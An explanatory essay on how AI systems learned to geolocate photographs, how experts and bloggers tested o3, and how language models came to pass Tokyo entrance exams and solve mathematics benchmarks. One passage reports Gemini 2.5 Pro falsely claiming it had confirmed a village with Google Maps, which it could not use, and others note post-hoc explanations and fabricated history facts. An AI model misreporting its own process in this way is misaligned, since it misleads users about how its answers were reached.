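Anthropic concluded that the best models were "approaching superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photographs. The models' results are impressive, and they were similar on pictures from after the models' training data ended, so memory of these particular photographs doesn't explain them. The comparison with people is much weaker, because nobody asked people to locate the same photographs. The human figures come from PIGEON's duels in 2023, which used Street View scenes that became harder with every round. The models were given tourists' photographs, which more often show something recognisable, but the human players could look around.

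Bellingcat checked Anthropic's claim with 52 photographs that had never appeared online. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, found that the top models placed more than half of them within 25 km of the correct location. Several models placed at least ten within 1 km, but none came close to finding the exact spot reliably.

Bellingcat's work often involves showing exactly where something happened, so that last step matters most. GeoGuessr's scoring barely rewards it, giving 4,998 points to an answer 500 metres off and 4,983 to one 5 km off. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, in which cutting the error from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km. Mao and colleagues found the same limit. When they asked for the name of a place, the five best models got the country right 81% to 89% of the time and the street right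 27% to 45% of the time, though only 11 questions were about streets.

### Which clues the models use

Expert players rely mostly on infrastructure. Talreja and colleagues collected 800 written explanations from the three players and sorted the clues they mentioned. Roadside objects such as poles and bollards were the most common, followed by vegetation and architecture. The players also used soil, road markings, number plates and the script on signs. Some clues are very specific. Short bollards with a black cap suggest Austria or the former Yugoslavia, and a yellow and black pattern on the end of a bridge suggests Panama. Other clues come from Street View itself, such as the camera's quality or the car that carried it.

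One way to find out which clues a program uses to locate a photograph is to examine the network. When Haas and colleagues mapped which parts of an image PIGEON gave most weight, they found vegetation, road markings, utility poles and signs, although nobody had programmed it to look for them.

The other way to find out which parts of a photograph a model relies on is to hide some of it and see whether the answer changes. This is better evidence because it shows cause and effect. Weyand and colleagues slid a grey box across photographs and recorded PlaNet's confidence in the correct location. In a Norwegian scene, covering the snowy mountains lowered its confidence most, while covering the house in the foreground made little difference. In a picture of Shanghai, covering the palm trees made PlaNet more confident, because palms are uncommon there.

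Mao and colleagues ran a similar test on recent models, removing the top or bottom half of every view. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model, kept 98% of its score, so it can apparently manage with whichever clues remain. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 33%, though part of its loss may be because models wasted steps tilting the camera towards the missing half.

### Whether the written explanations are accurate

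Language models can also give reasons for their answers, but these are only partly reliable. Talreja and his team compared models' explanations with those of experts, using a score out of 100 that rewards including the expert's clues and penalises adding others. The experts scored 57 against one another, since two people can recognise a country by different signs. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. As a control, a language model given the location but not the picture made up an explanation, which scored 18. The large models' explanations therefore contain real information from the image, but those of the small open models, which scored between 22 and 29, contain little.

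Models tended to state a location first and then list reasons that fitted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a roadside post as the standard German design, but the picture was from Czechia. In another case it correctly chose Ukraine, then wrote that a search on Google Maps had confirmed the exact village. It had no access to Google Maps, so the search cannot have influenced its guess. Models also missed small but useful details, such as distant snow poles, perhaps because software had shrunk the images.

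GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by more than ten percentage points at naming the country, but its explanations scored slightly lower. The explanation scores measured agreement with experts, so GPT-5's reasons were not necessarily false. It may have used good clues that the experts left out. Unlike the PlaNet experiment, the study did not test whether removing a stated clue would change the answer.

Sometimes the written reasoning does seem to reflect what went wrong. In an example from Anthropic, Mythos 5 correctly located a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 got stuck on a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand, and chose Melbourne and Wellington.

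### Where the methods fail

A photograph with few clues is hard for anyone to place. In a test described in Popular Science's *What to remove from photos before posting online*, three chatbots all recognized a picture of the Strand, a famous London street, but could name only the country when shown a nearly empty road in Russia. PIGEON was least certain about tunnels, forests, open water, dark scenes, stadiums and interiors. PIGEOTTO, which was trained on ordinary photographs, did better than its designers expected on some indoor pictures.

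PlaNet's accuracy depended heavily on the subject of the photograph. Its median error on the 2008 photographs was 75 km for famous buildings, 213 km for ordinary city scenes and 1,803 km for natural scenes without a landmark. Other pictures from the same trip can help. A photograph of a croissant could have been taken anywhere, but if the next one in the album shows the Eiffel Tower, it was probably taken in Paris. When Weyand and colleagues trained a version of PlaNet on whole albums, the share of photographs it placed within 25 km rose from 20% to 42%.

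Population density makes a similar difference. PIGEON's median error was under 10 km in the most densely populated fifth of its test locations and much higher in the countryside.

Programs also do worse in places that few people photograph. Nearly 5% of the IM2GPS database came from within 200 km of London, and another 4% from around New York. When Hays and Efros built a test with photographs spread evenly over the globe, the share of answers within 200 km of the true location fell from 16% to 2.3%. The program located nothing correctly in large parts of Africa, South America and Central Asia. A picture of the Brazilian rainforest usually matched one from Hawaii or Thailand, where tourists had taken more photographs.

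Newer systems depend less on having training photographs of a place. Haas and colleagues tested PIGEOTTO on Street View scenes, 92% of which were more than 100 metres from any of its Flickr training photographs. It placed 66% of the scenes within 750 km of their true location, compared with 27% for the best earlier system.

It is harder to say how far today's language models are still biased towards rich and much-visited countries. Mao and colleagues point out that Street View has few or no pictures of mainland China and much of Russia and Africa, so benchmarks built from it barely test the places where models are most likely to fail.

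## Was this skill expected, and how was it judged when it appeared?

In April 2025 people noticed that ChatGPT could often tell where a holiday photograph was taken. Many were amazed, although specialists had been publishing programs that did this since 2008. Nobody seems to have written before 2025 that locating photographs takes general intelligence, or that machines would never do it. But people had written a lot about how far machines were from understanding pictures at all.

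### What people expected of machine vision

A 2010 photograph shows Barack Obama putting his toe on a scale while an aide weighs himself. Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, identifies the aide as Marvin Nicholson, the president's trip director, and the place as a locker room at the University of Texas. In 2012 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, used the picture to explain why the state of AI depressed him.

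Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, listed what a viewer works out in half a second. Some of the people are only reflections in mirrors. The scale takes up very few pixels, so the viewer recognises it partly from the way the man is standing. Pressing on a scale makes it read too high, the man can't see Obama's foot, and people tend to be sensitive about their weight. The onlookers are amused because they know he is about to be confused. (Karpathy took the locker room for a hallway, so it is evidently possible to get the joke without getting everything right.)

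In the standard tests of 2012, programs gave a whole picture one label or drew boxes around objects. Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with the task ahead. He doubted that more data and a few better training tricks would be enough, and thought a machine might need a body and years of experience in the world. He came close to calling the task AI-complete, though he did not use the term.

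It is hard to say exactly when a machine met Karpathy's challenge. The photograph is no longer a fair test, because his explanation of it has been online since 2012 and models may have learned from it. The earliest plausible date is March 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 accepted images as well as text (quoted in Willison, 2023). Even then, models were far behind people at matching *New Yorker* cartoons with their captions. Progress since then has come mostly from more data and more training, without giving ChatGPT a body.

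A 2014 strip of the webcomic xkcd contained a milder forecast. In it, a programmer says she needs a few hours to make an app check whether a user's photo was taken in a national park, but "a research team and five years" to make it check whether the photo shows a bird. A hidden caption describes how the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, by contrast, underestimated the difficulty in the 1960s, when he assigned undergraduates a summer project to get a computer to identify objects.

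PetaPixel's *Flickr Responds to XKCD Challenge* reported in October 2014 that the photo-sharing company Flickr had answered the comic with a website that did both checks. Flickr said its vision team had spent about a year teaching neural networks to recognise more than 1,000 kinds of thing, including birds. According to explain xkcd's *1425*, the company said the bird check had taken "less than 5 years to build" and could still be improved. The comic's estimate was therefore reasonable for a team starting from nothing, but teams had started work on the problem years earlier. The programmer Willison (2024), in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, called the problem trivially easy.

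In the comic, finding the location is the easy half of the job only because phones store GPS coordinates with their photos. Without the coordinates, the app would have had to work out the place from the picture, which in 2014 was much harder than recognizing a bird.

### Visual question answering

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues used the term "AI-complete" in *VQA* (2015). Their task was visual question answering, in which a program answers an ordinary-language question about a picture, such as "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" They were disappointed by image captioning because programs could write reasonable captions from a rough impression of the scene and statistics about which words follow one another. They wanted a task that required knowledge from more than one field and could be scored clearly.

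Others adopted this meaning, which is much weaker than the one from the 1980s. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey, called the task "truly AI-complete" because it needs knowledge beyond a single subdomain. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) used the term for tasks that require combining several fields of AI. A program that joins an image recogniser to a language processor could meet either description without having general intelligence.

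Agrawal and colleagues got difficult questions by asking online workers to stump a "smart robot" with something that any person could answer from the picture. Ten other workers answered each question, and a program's answer earned full marks if at least three of them had given it. People scored 83.3% and the best program 58.2%. A program that always answered "yes" scored 30%, and one that was not given the picture scored 50%, so much of the best program's success came from matching questions with their usual answers.

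Six years later, *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reported results similar to or slightly better than people's. The system, built at the Chinese company Alibaba, chose most answers from a fixed list of 3,129. It sent questions about clocks and written text to separate modules, which the team had built after noticing that the main program handled such questions badly. The system could only answer short questions about pictures. Doing well on the benchmark therefore did not require general intelligence, though answering every possible question about a picture might.

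One question in the 2015 collection was "Where was this picture taken?" Workers thought a child aged nine to twelve could answer it, so they presumably had in mind an answer like "at the beach" rather than coordinates. This is about as close as anyone came to putting geolocation on a list of AI-complete tasks. Hays and Efros thought that further progress would need higher-level reasoning, but not that it would need a human-level mind.

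### The beach and the five pictures

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in mid-April 2025. Both models could crop, rotate and enlarge a picture while reasoning about it, and could search the web. On 17 April, TechCrunch's *the latest viral chatgpt trend is doing reverse location search from photos* (2025) described users getting o3 to identify cities, restaurants and bars from small visual clues. The same day, BGR's *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (2025) called this "slightly terrifying".

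The episode became better known later that month through Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. She gave o3 a photograph of a beach, and it correctly identified Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. It gave weak reasons, writing that the colour and grain of the sand matched many Californian beaches and that winters there often produce the same thick grey sky. Some people suspected that o3 had read location data hidden in the file, traced Piper's internet address or remembered where she lived from earlier chats.

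In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to rule out such explanations. One picture came from Google Street View, and the rest were his own old photographs, which had never been online. He used screenshots to remove hidden data and flipped every picture left to right. He gave o3 a long set of instructions that Piper had written for it. He tried five pictures and then added a sixth, of a house he used to rent.

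| Picture | True location | o3's best guess | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat, empty plain | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | The Llano Estacado, then a point west of Muleshoe, Texas | 180 km |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Kala Pattar, near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep | A few km |
| A student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example | 3,400 km |
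| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest | 3,000 km |
| Close-up of brown water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi, India | 1,800 km |
| A house | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota | 850 km |

Alexander gave the error for the plain, and the other errors are straight-line estimates. Some of the wrong answers were partly right. o3 dated the student's room to between 2000 and 2007, and Alexander had taken the picture in about 2005. The Mekong was o3's fourth guess for the brown water and became its first when Alexander said the photograph was from 2008, though o3 then chose a stretch far downstream in Cambodia.

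The strangest result was that o3 did worse on the photo of the house than on the photo of the empty plain, even though the house offered far more clues. Alexander looked up the Minnesota street o3 had named and found it uncannily similar to his old one. He concluded that Piper's result was not due to cheating or coincidence.

### Patterson's match

Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked Master I, just below the Champion Division, played o3 over five rounds at the end of April. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes his report that o3 named all five countries correctly and twice came within a few hundred metres. *AI Triumphs Over GeoGuessr Master in Landmark Visual Analysis Challenge* gives the final score as 23,179 to 22,054 in o3's favour.

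The win was narrow. Willison (2025) points out in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 made the better guess in only two of the five rounds, but won those by larger margins. Under the scoring formula the PIGEON team worked out, a single guess 380 km off loses as many points as the gap between the two players' final scores. o3 also searched the web in two of the rounds.

Patterson also tested the suspicion about hidden data by adding false GPS coordinates to the files. o3 detected that they pointed to suburban Bangkok while the picture showed a coffee-growing region of the Andes, and did not use them. After about 20 rounds in all, he judged o3 comparable to players of his own rank or better (quoted in Hasnain, 2025, *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*). He usually guessed in under two minutes, while o3 often took more than four.

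### What readers found

Alexander's readers got much less consistent results with their own photographs. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* reports the most thorough test, in which a reader called Disordered Fermion tried ten pictures, using Piper's instructions and a new conversation for each.

| True location | o3's guess | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resort on the Gulf of Papagayo, Costa Rica | The same resort, after a follow-up question | None |
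| Fort Frederick State Park, Maryland | The same park | None |
| Jerusalem | A valley in Jerusalem, after a follow-up question | Under 1 km |
| Ford Piquette plant, Detroit | Packard Building, Detroit | 3 km |
| Gatlinburg, Tennessee | Atlanta, Georgia | 230 km |
| Spruce Knob, West Virginia | Mount Rogers, Virginia | 280 km |
| College Park, Maryland | Lansing, Michigan | 760 km |
| Six Flags park, New Jersey | Southern California | 3,800 km |
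| Buffalo, New York | South Wales | 5,500 km |
| Central Illinois | Honshu, Japan | 10,500 km |

The median error is about 255 km, which is good for an amateur, but three of the ten guesses were thousands of kilometres off. Other readers reported similar extremes. One watched o3 spend five minutes on a partly hidden shop name that a person would have read at once, and then find the exact French town square. It placed the same reader's mountain scene from Kyrgyzstan in Colorado.

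After o3 failed to locate another reader's street scenes from Siberia, Alexander first wondered whether it was good at nature and bad at buildings. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, that reader then tried a natural scene from Bashkortostan, a Russian region near the Urals. o3 did just as badly, and its first guess was Poland.

Disordered Fermion had a better explanation, that o3 did well in places where tourists take a lot of pictures. Piper's beach and the path to Everest fit this, as do the failures in Michigan and Siberia. Alexander tested it with more of his own bad photographs of mountains. o3 recognised Mount Fuji and missed Mount Olympus, which he thought got fewer tourists. It also could not place a reader's view from a remote part of Virginia, of which there were apparently only three pictures online, even though the view included a mountain range that local people might have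 recognised.

Some apparent successes were due to memory. The reader with the Virginia picture noticed that o3 began naming the right town for photographs of the family farm after the town had come up in an earlier conversation. It had also located a small island in the Philippines that the reader had once asked ChatGPT for travel advice about. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and entertaining*, Patterson describes how o3 found the exact start of a trail and then referred to his living nearby. Memory is a less likely explanation for Alexander's Nepal result, because he had never given o3 any information suggesting he had been there.

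### Beyond human imagination, or the top of the human range?

Alexander was interested in GeoGuessr because of an argument that, just as a chimpanzee in a tree may feel safe from people because it cannot imagine a ladder or a helicopter, people may be unable to imagine what a superintelligent machine might do. He wrote that watching o3 was the first time he had really felt like the chimpanzee. By the end of his tests he was slightly calmer, because o3 seemed to use clues that people understand, such as plants, rocks and the colour of the sky, and it failed when a picture had too few of them.

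Several readers doubted that the skill had ever been unimaginable. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes can tell which part of London a man has walked through from the mud on his clothes. Someone who knew every landscape as well as Holmes knew London's soil could do what o3 did. This seems right, though a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

One reader stressed that vision systems commonly exploit patterns in the pixels that people cannot see. Talreja and colleagues also tested written explanations and found them only partly reliable. Alexander therefore should not have taken much comfort from o3's explanations about rocks and plants. The pattern of its failures is better evidence that it has no mysterious ability to read location from any picture, since a model with that ability should not do so much worse in places tourists rarely visit.

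The writer Romero (2025), in *OpenAI o3's GeoGuessr Skills Reveal Something Deeply Unsettling About AI*, drew a different lesson, that a model may fail a test because the tester asked badly. He quoted the blogger Gwern Branwen: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence." Romero thought Piper's instructions were a striking example, because o3 seemed to play much worse without them.

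The maxim is sound, but a later test did not support the example. Piper had built up her instructions by asking o3, after each mistake, how it could have avoided the error. Goedecke tested them on 200 photographs from public collections in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026). o3's median error was 83 km with a simple request and 102 km with Piper's instructions. It placed almost the same number of photographs within 25 km either way (58 and 59). The difference in the medians may be chance, but there is no sign that the instructions helped. Goedecke spent about six hours and $15 on the test, and was surprised that nobody had done it at the time.

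Others thought o3 was only as good as the best human players, and that most people underrate those players. Alex Zavoluk, one of Alexander's readers, recommended watching Trevor Rainbolt, a GeoGuessr player who makes comparable guesses within seconds while talking about something else. Patterson's match supports this view, and some people who tried his five pictures beat o3's score.

Alexander objected that Patterson had not used Piper's instructions, but Goedecke's test has since shown that they make no difference. His better objection was that the test was too easy. About half of Patterson's pictures contained signs with place names, and Alexander, with no training, could often get within 80 km. On a test that easy, the winner may be whoever happens to click a little closer. But results on harder tests were similar. On GeoBench, which according to Epoch AI takes its pictures from five GeoGuessr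 community maps, the best models of the time were about equal to professionals, and o3 was not the top model.

It is less clear how o3 compared with experts on pictures without roads. Rainbolt, like other experts, relies heavily on roadside clues, and his videos of guesses from bare sky may show only the lucky ones. Nobody tested professionals on Piper's picture of a beach or Alexander's picture of rocks under controlled conditions. One reader guessed a spot about 300 km from the rocks by narrowing the location to Nepal's two most popular treks and picking the wrong one, which is more ordinary reasoning than the result suggests. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 50 private selfies in which o3 was far more accurate than people, but those people were not experts.

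### Special training or an older ability?

Daniel Kang, another of Alexander's readers, argued that o3's skill should not much change anyone's view of AI. A photograph with known coordinates is ideal for training a reasoning model because software can check the model's answer, and Kang thought OpenAI had probably trained o3 on many such tasks. If so, its success, like PIGEON's, would be weak evidence of general intelligence.

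Alexander found this plausible, and there is some circumstantial evidence for it. One reader reported that when given a landscape with a road and no question, o3 started playing GeoGuessr about a third of the time. But a model might also do this because captions on the web often include where a picture was taken. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed that it trained o3 on the game.

Earlier models could do much the same, which is the main evidence against Kang's explanation. According to *chatgpt is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos*, TechCrunch found that GPT-4o, released without o3's method of reasoning about images, gave the same correct answer "more often than not". Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* also reports TechCrunch's view that o3 was not much better. On another benchmark, DeepGuessr, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 came close to the reasoning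 models, and the older o1 came first. ETHAN's 2024 results at GeoGuessr also count against Kang's explanation.

So the basic ability was not new in April 2025 and probably came from general training on pictures and text, though special training may still have improved it. Goedecke found that two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, did worse than o3 on his photographs, with median errors of 163 km and 157 km. This would make sense if OpenAI had trained o3 for the task and then stopped, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

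### Who could have predicted it

One reader of Astral Codex Ten wrote, "I don't think anyone predicted LLMs would be good at this." Another replied that the skill was inevitable once language models could take images, because the web contains so many photographs with text that gives their location. This reader cited PlaNet, CLIP and PIGEON, and added that nobody believes such papers until the ability appears in ChatGPT.

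The papers' publication dates support this claim, even though it is made in hindsight. From 2016, a specialist who knew PlaNet's results could have predicted that a trained network would work out where photographs were taken better than ordinary travellers. From the middle of 2023, PIGEON made it reasonable to expect machines to match the best players. PIGEON was built on CLIP, a general-purpose network, so it was a fairly short step to expect the same of a general model that accepted pictures. By 2024, ETHAN had provided direct evidence of this.

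The public had little reason to expect this skill before 17 April 2025, and even specialists do not seem to have published a forecast that chatbots would acquire it by a given date. One of Alexander's readers said they had never thought about the question and that it was now too late to test what they would have guessed. The reader instead made predictions about other abilities, with 8 out of 10 confidence that a model could identify a chemical compound from a sketch of its structure and 5 out of 10 that it could tell where someone had made an audio recording.

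## Did university exams and mathematical proof need general intelligence?

In 2011, a Japanese team chose a university entrance exam as a target for AI. The team published its program's scores and its reasons for giving up. Language models passed the exam in 2025 and outscored the top human applicants in 2026. In mathematics, they went from failing most school-competition problems in 2021 to proving the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician in November 2026.

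### The Todai Robot Project

The National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo started the Todai Robot Project in 2011, led by the mathematician Noriko Arai. The "robot" was software, and "Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo, Japan's top university. Applicants take a national multiple-choice test and then the university's own written exam. NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) says the project aimed to score high on the national test by 2016 and pass the university's exam in 2021.

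Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's directors, explained the choice of target by comparing it with shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Beating a professional at shogi is much harder for a person than getting into the University of Tokyo, but it is easier for a computer because the rules are exact. He thought the exam required handling information in a more human-like way, though it needed less common sense than a primary school exam. He gave the example of a factory that builds 3 cars a day and has to build 12. A program without the concepts of "car" and "factory" could easily calculate integrals but would fail to identify this as a division problem.

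His colleague Tetsunari Inamura said that a pass would be "just the first step towards true intelligence". He described a school science question that asks in what order beans stuck to a metal rod with butter will fall off when a candle heats one end. He expected a program that had passed the Tokyo exam to get this question wrong. So the team did not consider the exam AI-complete, though they expected it to require several kinds of AI working together.

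### How the program worked and what it scored

The team built a separate program for each subject. In mathematics, one part translated the Japanese text into logical formulas and another part solved them. A typical technique is to remove a variable. For example, "there is a real number *x* with *x*² + *bx* + *c* = 0" is true exactly when *b*² − 4*c* ≥ 0, which no longer contains *x*. In physics, the program simulated the situation in the question and chose the answer closest to the result. For history essays, according to *The Limits of AI*, the program searched textbooks and Wikipedia for suitable sentences, arranged them and polished the text.

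NII's *センター試験模試6科目で偏差値50以上* (2016), a press release, gives its scores on mock versions of the national test.

| Subject (maximum) | Average student, 2016 | Program, 2015 | Program, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese (200) | 96.8 | 90 | 96 |
| Mathematics IA (100) | 54.4 | 75 | 70 |
| Mathematics IIB (100) | 46.5 | 77 | 59 |
| English, written (200) | 92.9 | 80 | 95 |
| English, listening (50) | 26.3 | 16 | 14 |
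| Physics (100) | 45.8 | 42 | 62 |
| Japanese history (100) | 47.3 | 55 | 52 |
| World history (100) | 44.8 | 76 | 77 |

Japanese schools convert such results into a deviation score,

50 + 10 × (score − average) / standard deviation,

so that an average student gets 50. The program's total of 525 out of 950 gave it 57.1, enough for an 80% chance of admission to at least one course at 512 of Japan's 584 private universities.

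Staff helped the program earn these scores by translating the physics questions into a form it could process and correcting some of its readings of the mathematics questions. Without those corrections, it would have scored 43 on each mathematics paper, which is below average.

On a mock of the University of Tokyo's written exam, the program completely solved four of the six mathematics problems for science applicants without any help. It scored 80 out of 120 in mathematics, compared with a student average of 30.8. In world history it scored 16 out of 60, slightly above the average of 14.5, but its long essay earned only 3 points out of 20.

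### Why Arai's team gave up

On 14 November 2016 the team announced that it was abandoning its goal. The program's overall result had barely changed in a year and was still too low for admission to the University of Tokyo. Arai told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum".

Arai later made a stronger claim in *子どもたちの読解力向上に向け、組織的な対策を*, an article for schools. She wrote that neither current nor near-future AI could understand meaning. Because it could only give statistical answers based on large amounts of data, she argued, it would fail on unfamiliar problems and could not get into the most selective national universities. She also worried that most high school students had scored lower than a program that could not read, and developed a reading test to find out why.

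Her diagnosis fitted her own program, which did best on questions that a solver or a textbook search could mostly handle, and was only average at Japanese and written English. Her forecast was weaker because, as with Bar-Hillel's forecast about translation, the failure of one set of methods is poor evidence about how later methods will do. English reading improved first. NII's *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* reports that in 2019 an AI system from the telecommunications company NTT, a member of the project, scored 185 out of 200 on the written English paper of the real national test. By then NTT's researchers were using pretrained language models.

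Early chatbots' errors still gave Arai's view some support. In *生成AIの教育に及ぼす影響について*, a set of slides for Japan's education ministry, Arai (2024) showed a ChatGPT answer to a history question from the university's 2022 exam. The examiner gave it zero. Every century in the answer was wrong, and ChatGPT wrote that Babur, who conquered northern India in the sixteenth century, had conquered Turkestan in the thirteenth. Arai saw no prospect of a fundamental fix for such fabrications.

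### The same exam in 2025 and 2026

The Tokyo company LifePrompt has given language models the University of Tokyo's entrance exam each year since 2024, with teachers from a large cram school marking the written answers. GPT-4 failed in 2024. Slides by the university's Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab give the 2025 results for Science III, the medical track and the hardest to enter. The pass mark was 368.7 out of 550. OpenAI's o1 scored 374 and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 369.

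Within a year of these narrow passes, ChatGPT was beating the top applicants. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities’ entrance exams with highest scores* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking scored 503 on the University of Tokyo's science exam, against 453 for the best successful applicant to Science III, and 452 against 434 in the humanities. It also beat the top applicants in law and medicine at Kyoto University. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that it scored a perfect 120 in Tokyo's science mathematics, up from 38 a year earlier. Arai's hand-built program had scored 80 on a mock version of that paper in 2016, so it may have been better at this subject than the first language model to pass the whole exam.

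*2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026), by the cram school company Nagase, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 all scored above 80% in both the humanities and the sciences on the 2026 exam, where about 60% is usually enough to pass. All three had perfect scores in humanities mathematics. Satoshi Kurihara, the head of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, said that people and AI should not compete on the same terms, because AI is so good at absorbing existing data. AI is good at that, but recall does not explain these scores very well, because Nagase tested the models immediately after the exam ended, before the answers could have spread online.

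ChatGPT got only 25% on essay questions in subjects such as world history, although history should have been the models' best subject if they had relied mainly on memory. Nagase's markers found that in Japanese history the models tended to summarise the sources they were given when they needed to give an interpretation in historians' terms. The models also had trouble with diagrams. In one problem that required drawing a region on a plane, Claude derived the right formulas but could not draw the region.

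Arai was therefore wrong about the exam, and Miyao was wrong about the order in which machines would master school subjects. GPT-4 solved about 92% of a standard set of primary-school word problems in 2023, a year before it failed the Tokyo exam. Miyao's order did hold for programs that needed formulas as input. Machines also began passing university exams elsewhere in 2023, including one on which the economist Bryan Caplan had bet against them.

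### Why proof seemed to need more than calculation

The best-known argument that mathematics is beyond machines came from the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It relies on a 1931 theorem by Kurt Gödel, who showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic, a true sentence that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that the sentence is true, so no fixed set of rules, and hence no computer program, can capture what mathematicians do.

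The usual reply is that a person can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules a human brain might follow. The argument also has little bearing on most theorems, because a conjecture may well have a proof within the standard rules, and then the difficulty is finding it.

Claims about contest mathematics were more modest. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two days, each worth 7 points, and requires full proofs. Daniel Selsam, who helped set up a challenge in 2019 to build an AI that could win gold there, said the problems were about the hardest that clever people can learn to solve fairly reliably. His description implies that the IMO is demanding, but not that it needs general intelligence.

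Research was different, because a major open problem seemed to need ideas that nobody had yet had. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect the solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new link between areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes him, and also recalls that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) imagined an AI converting the solar system into computers to settle the hypothesis. Bostrom was describing a machine that pursues a harmless goal by dangerous means, not claiming that only a general intelligence could find the proof. After the hypothesis was proved, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, called it "the obvious coal mine canary" in a post reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove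 the Riemann Hypothesis*.

### The MATH benchmark

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. The best model scored 6.9%. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist got 90%. The team calculated that if scores kept following the same trend with model size, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (adjustable numbers) to reach 40%, compared with GPT-3's 1.75 × 10¹¹. They concluded that scaling alone would be impractical and that the field probably needed new algorithms. At least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

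In June 2022, Google's Minerva, a model with 540 billion parameters, scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, far sooner than forecasters had expected. Google had built it by further training its language model PaLM on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva wrote out its steps, produced many solutions to each problem and gave the most common final answer. With one solution per problem, it scored 33.6%.

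Hendrycks and his colleagues were right in the narrow sense that making models larger was not enough by itself to do well on MATH. But the other changes needed were much simpler than "new algorithms" suggests. Results from models that answered without much working were a poor guide to how well models would do once they had learned to show it. By late 2024 o1 scored about 95%, and MATH was no longer useful for comparing the best models.

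### Learning from answers that software can check

Reasoning models use their written steps as scratch paper. This helps because a language model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, and because it can detect a contradiction in an approach it has written down and start again.

Developers call the training that favours successful attempts reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published its method for R1 in January 2025. For each problem the model writes a group of solutions, and a program gives each one a reward *r* of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each solution then gets the value

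*A* = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes the tokens of solutions with a positive *A* more probable and those with a negative *A* less probable. Suppose two of eight solutions to a problem are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so *A* is about 1.73 for the right solutions and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves in some attempts but not all.

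This kind of training raised an early version of R1's score on a 2024 American contest from 15.6% to 71%. The model improved without being shown how to reason during the training, and its solutions grew longer as it did. But the method rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument, which is a much bigger problem in contests that require a proof than in those that require only a number.

### Formal proof checkers

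One way to reward a model for correct proofs is to have it write them in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the model can write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and state that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*). Lean accepts this because it follows from the rules of arithmetic. If the model writes 2*mn* instead, Lean rejects the step, however convincing the surrounding text is.

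Checking proofs in Lean suits language models, which produce plausible errors. A model can propose thousands of bad arguments, and Lean accepts only a valid one. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. People still have to check that this is the statement they wanted to prove.

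Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by attempting millions of problems in Lean and was rewarded when the checker accepted its proofs. In 2024 it and a companion program for geometry scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped mark the answers, was impressed that the program found a construction that was far from obvious. But he guessed that machines were still a breakthrough or two short of making mathematicians redundant.

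### From gold to a perfect score

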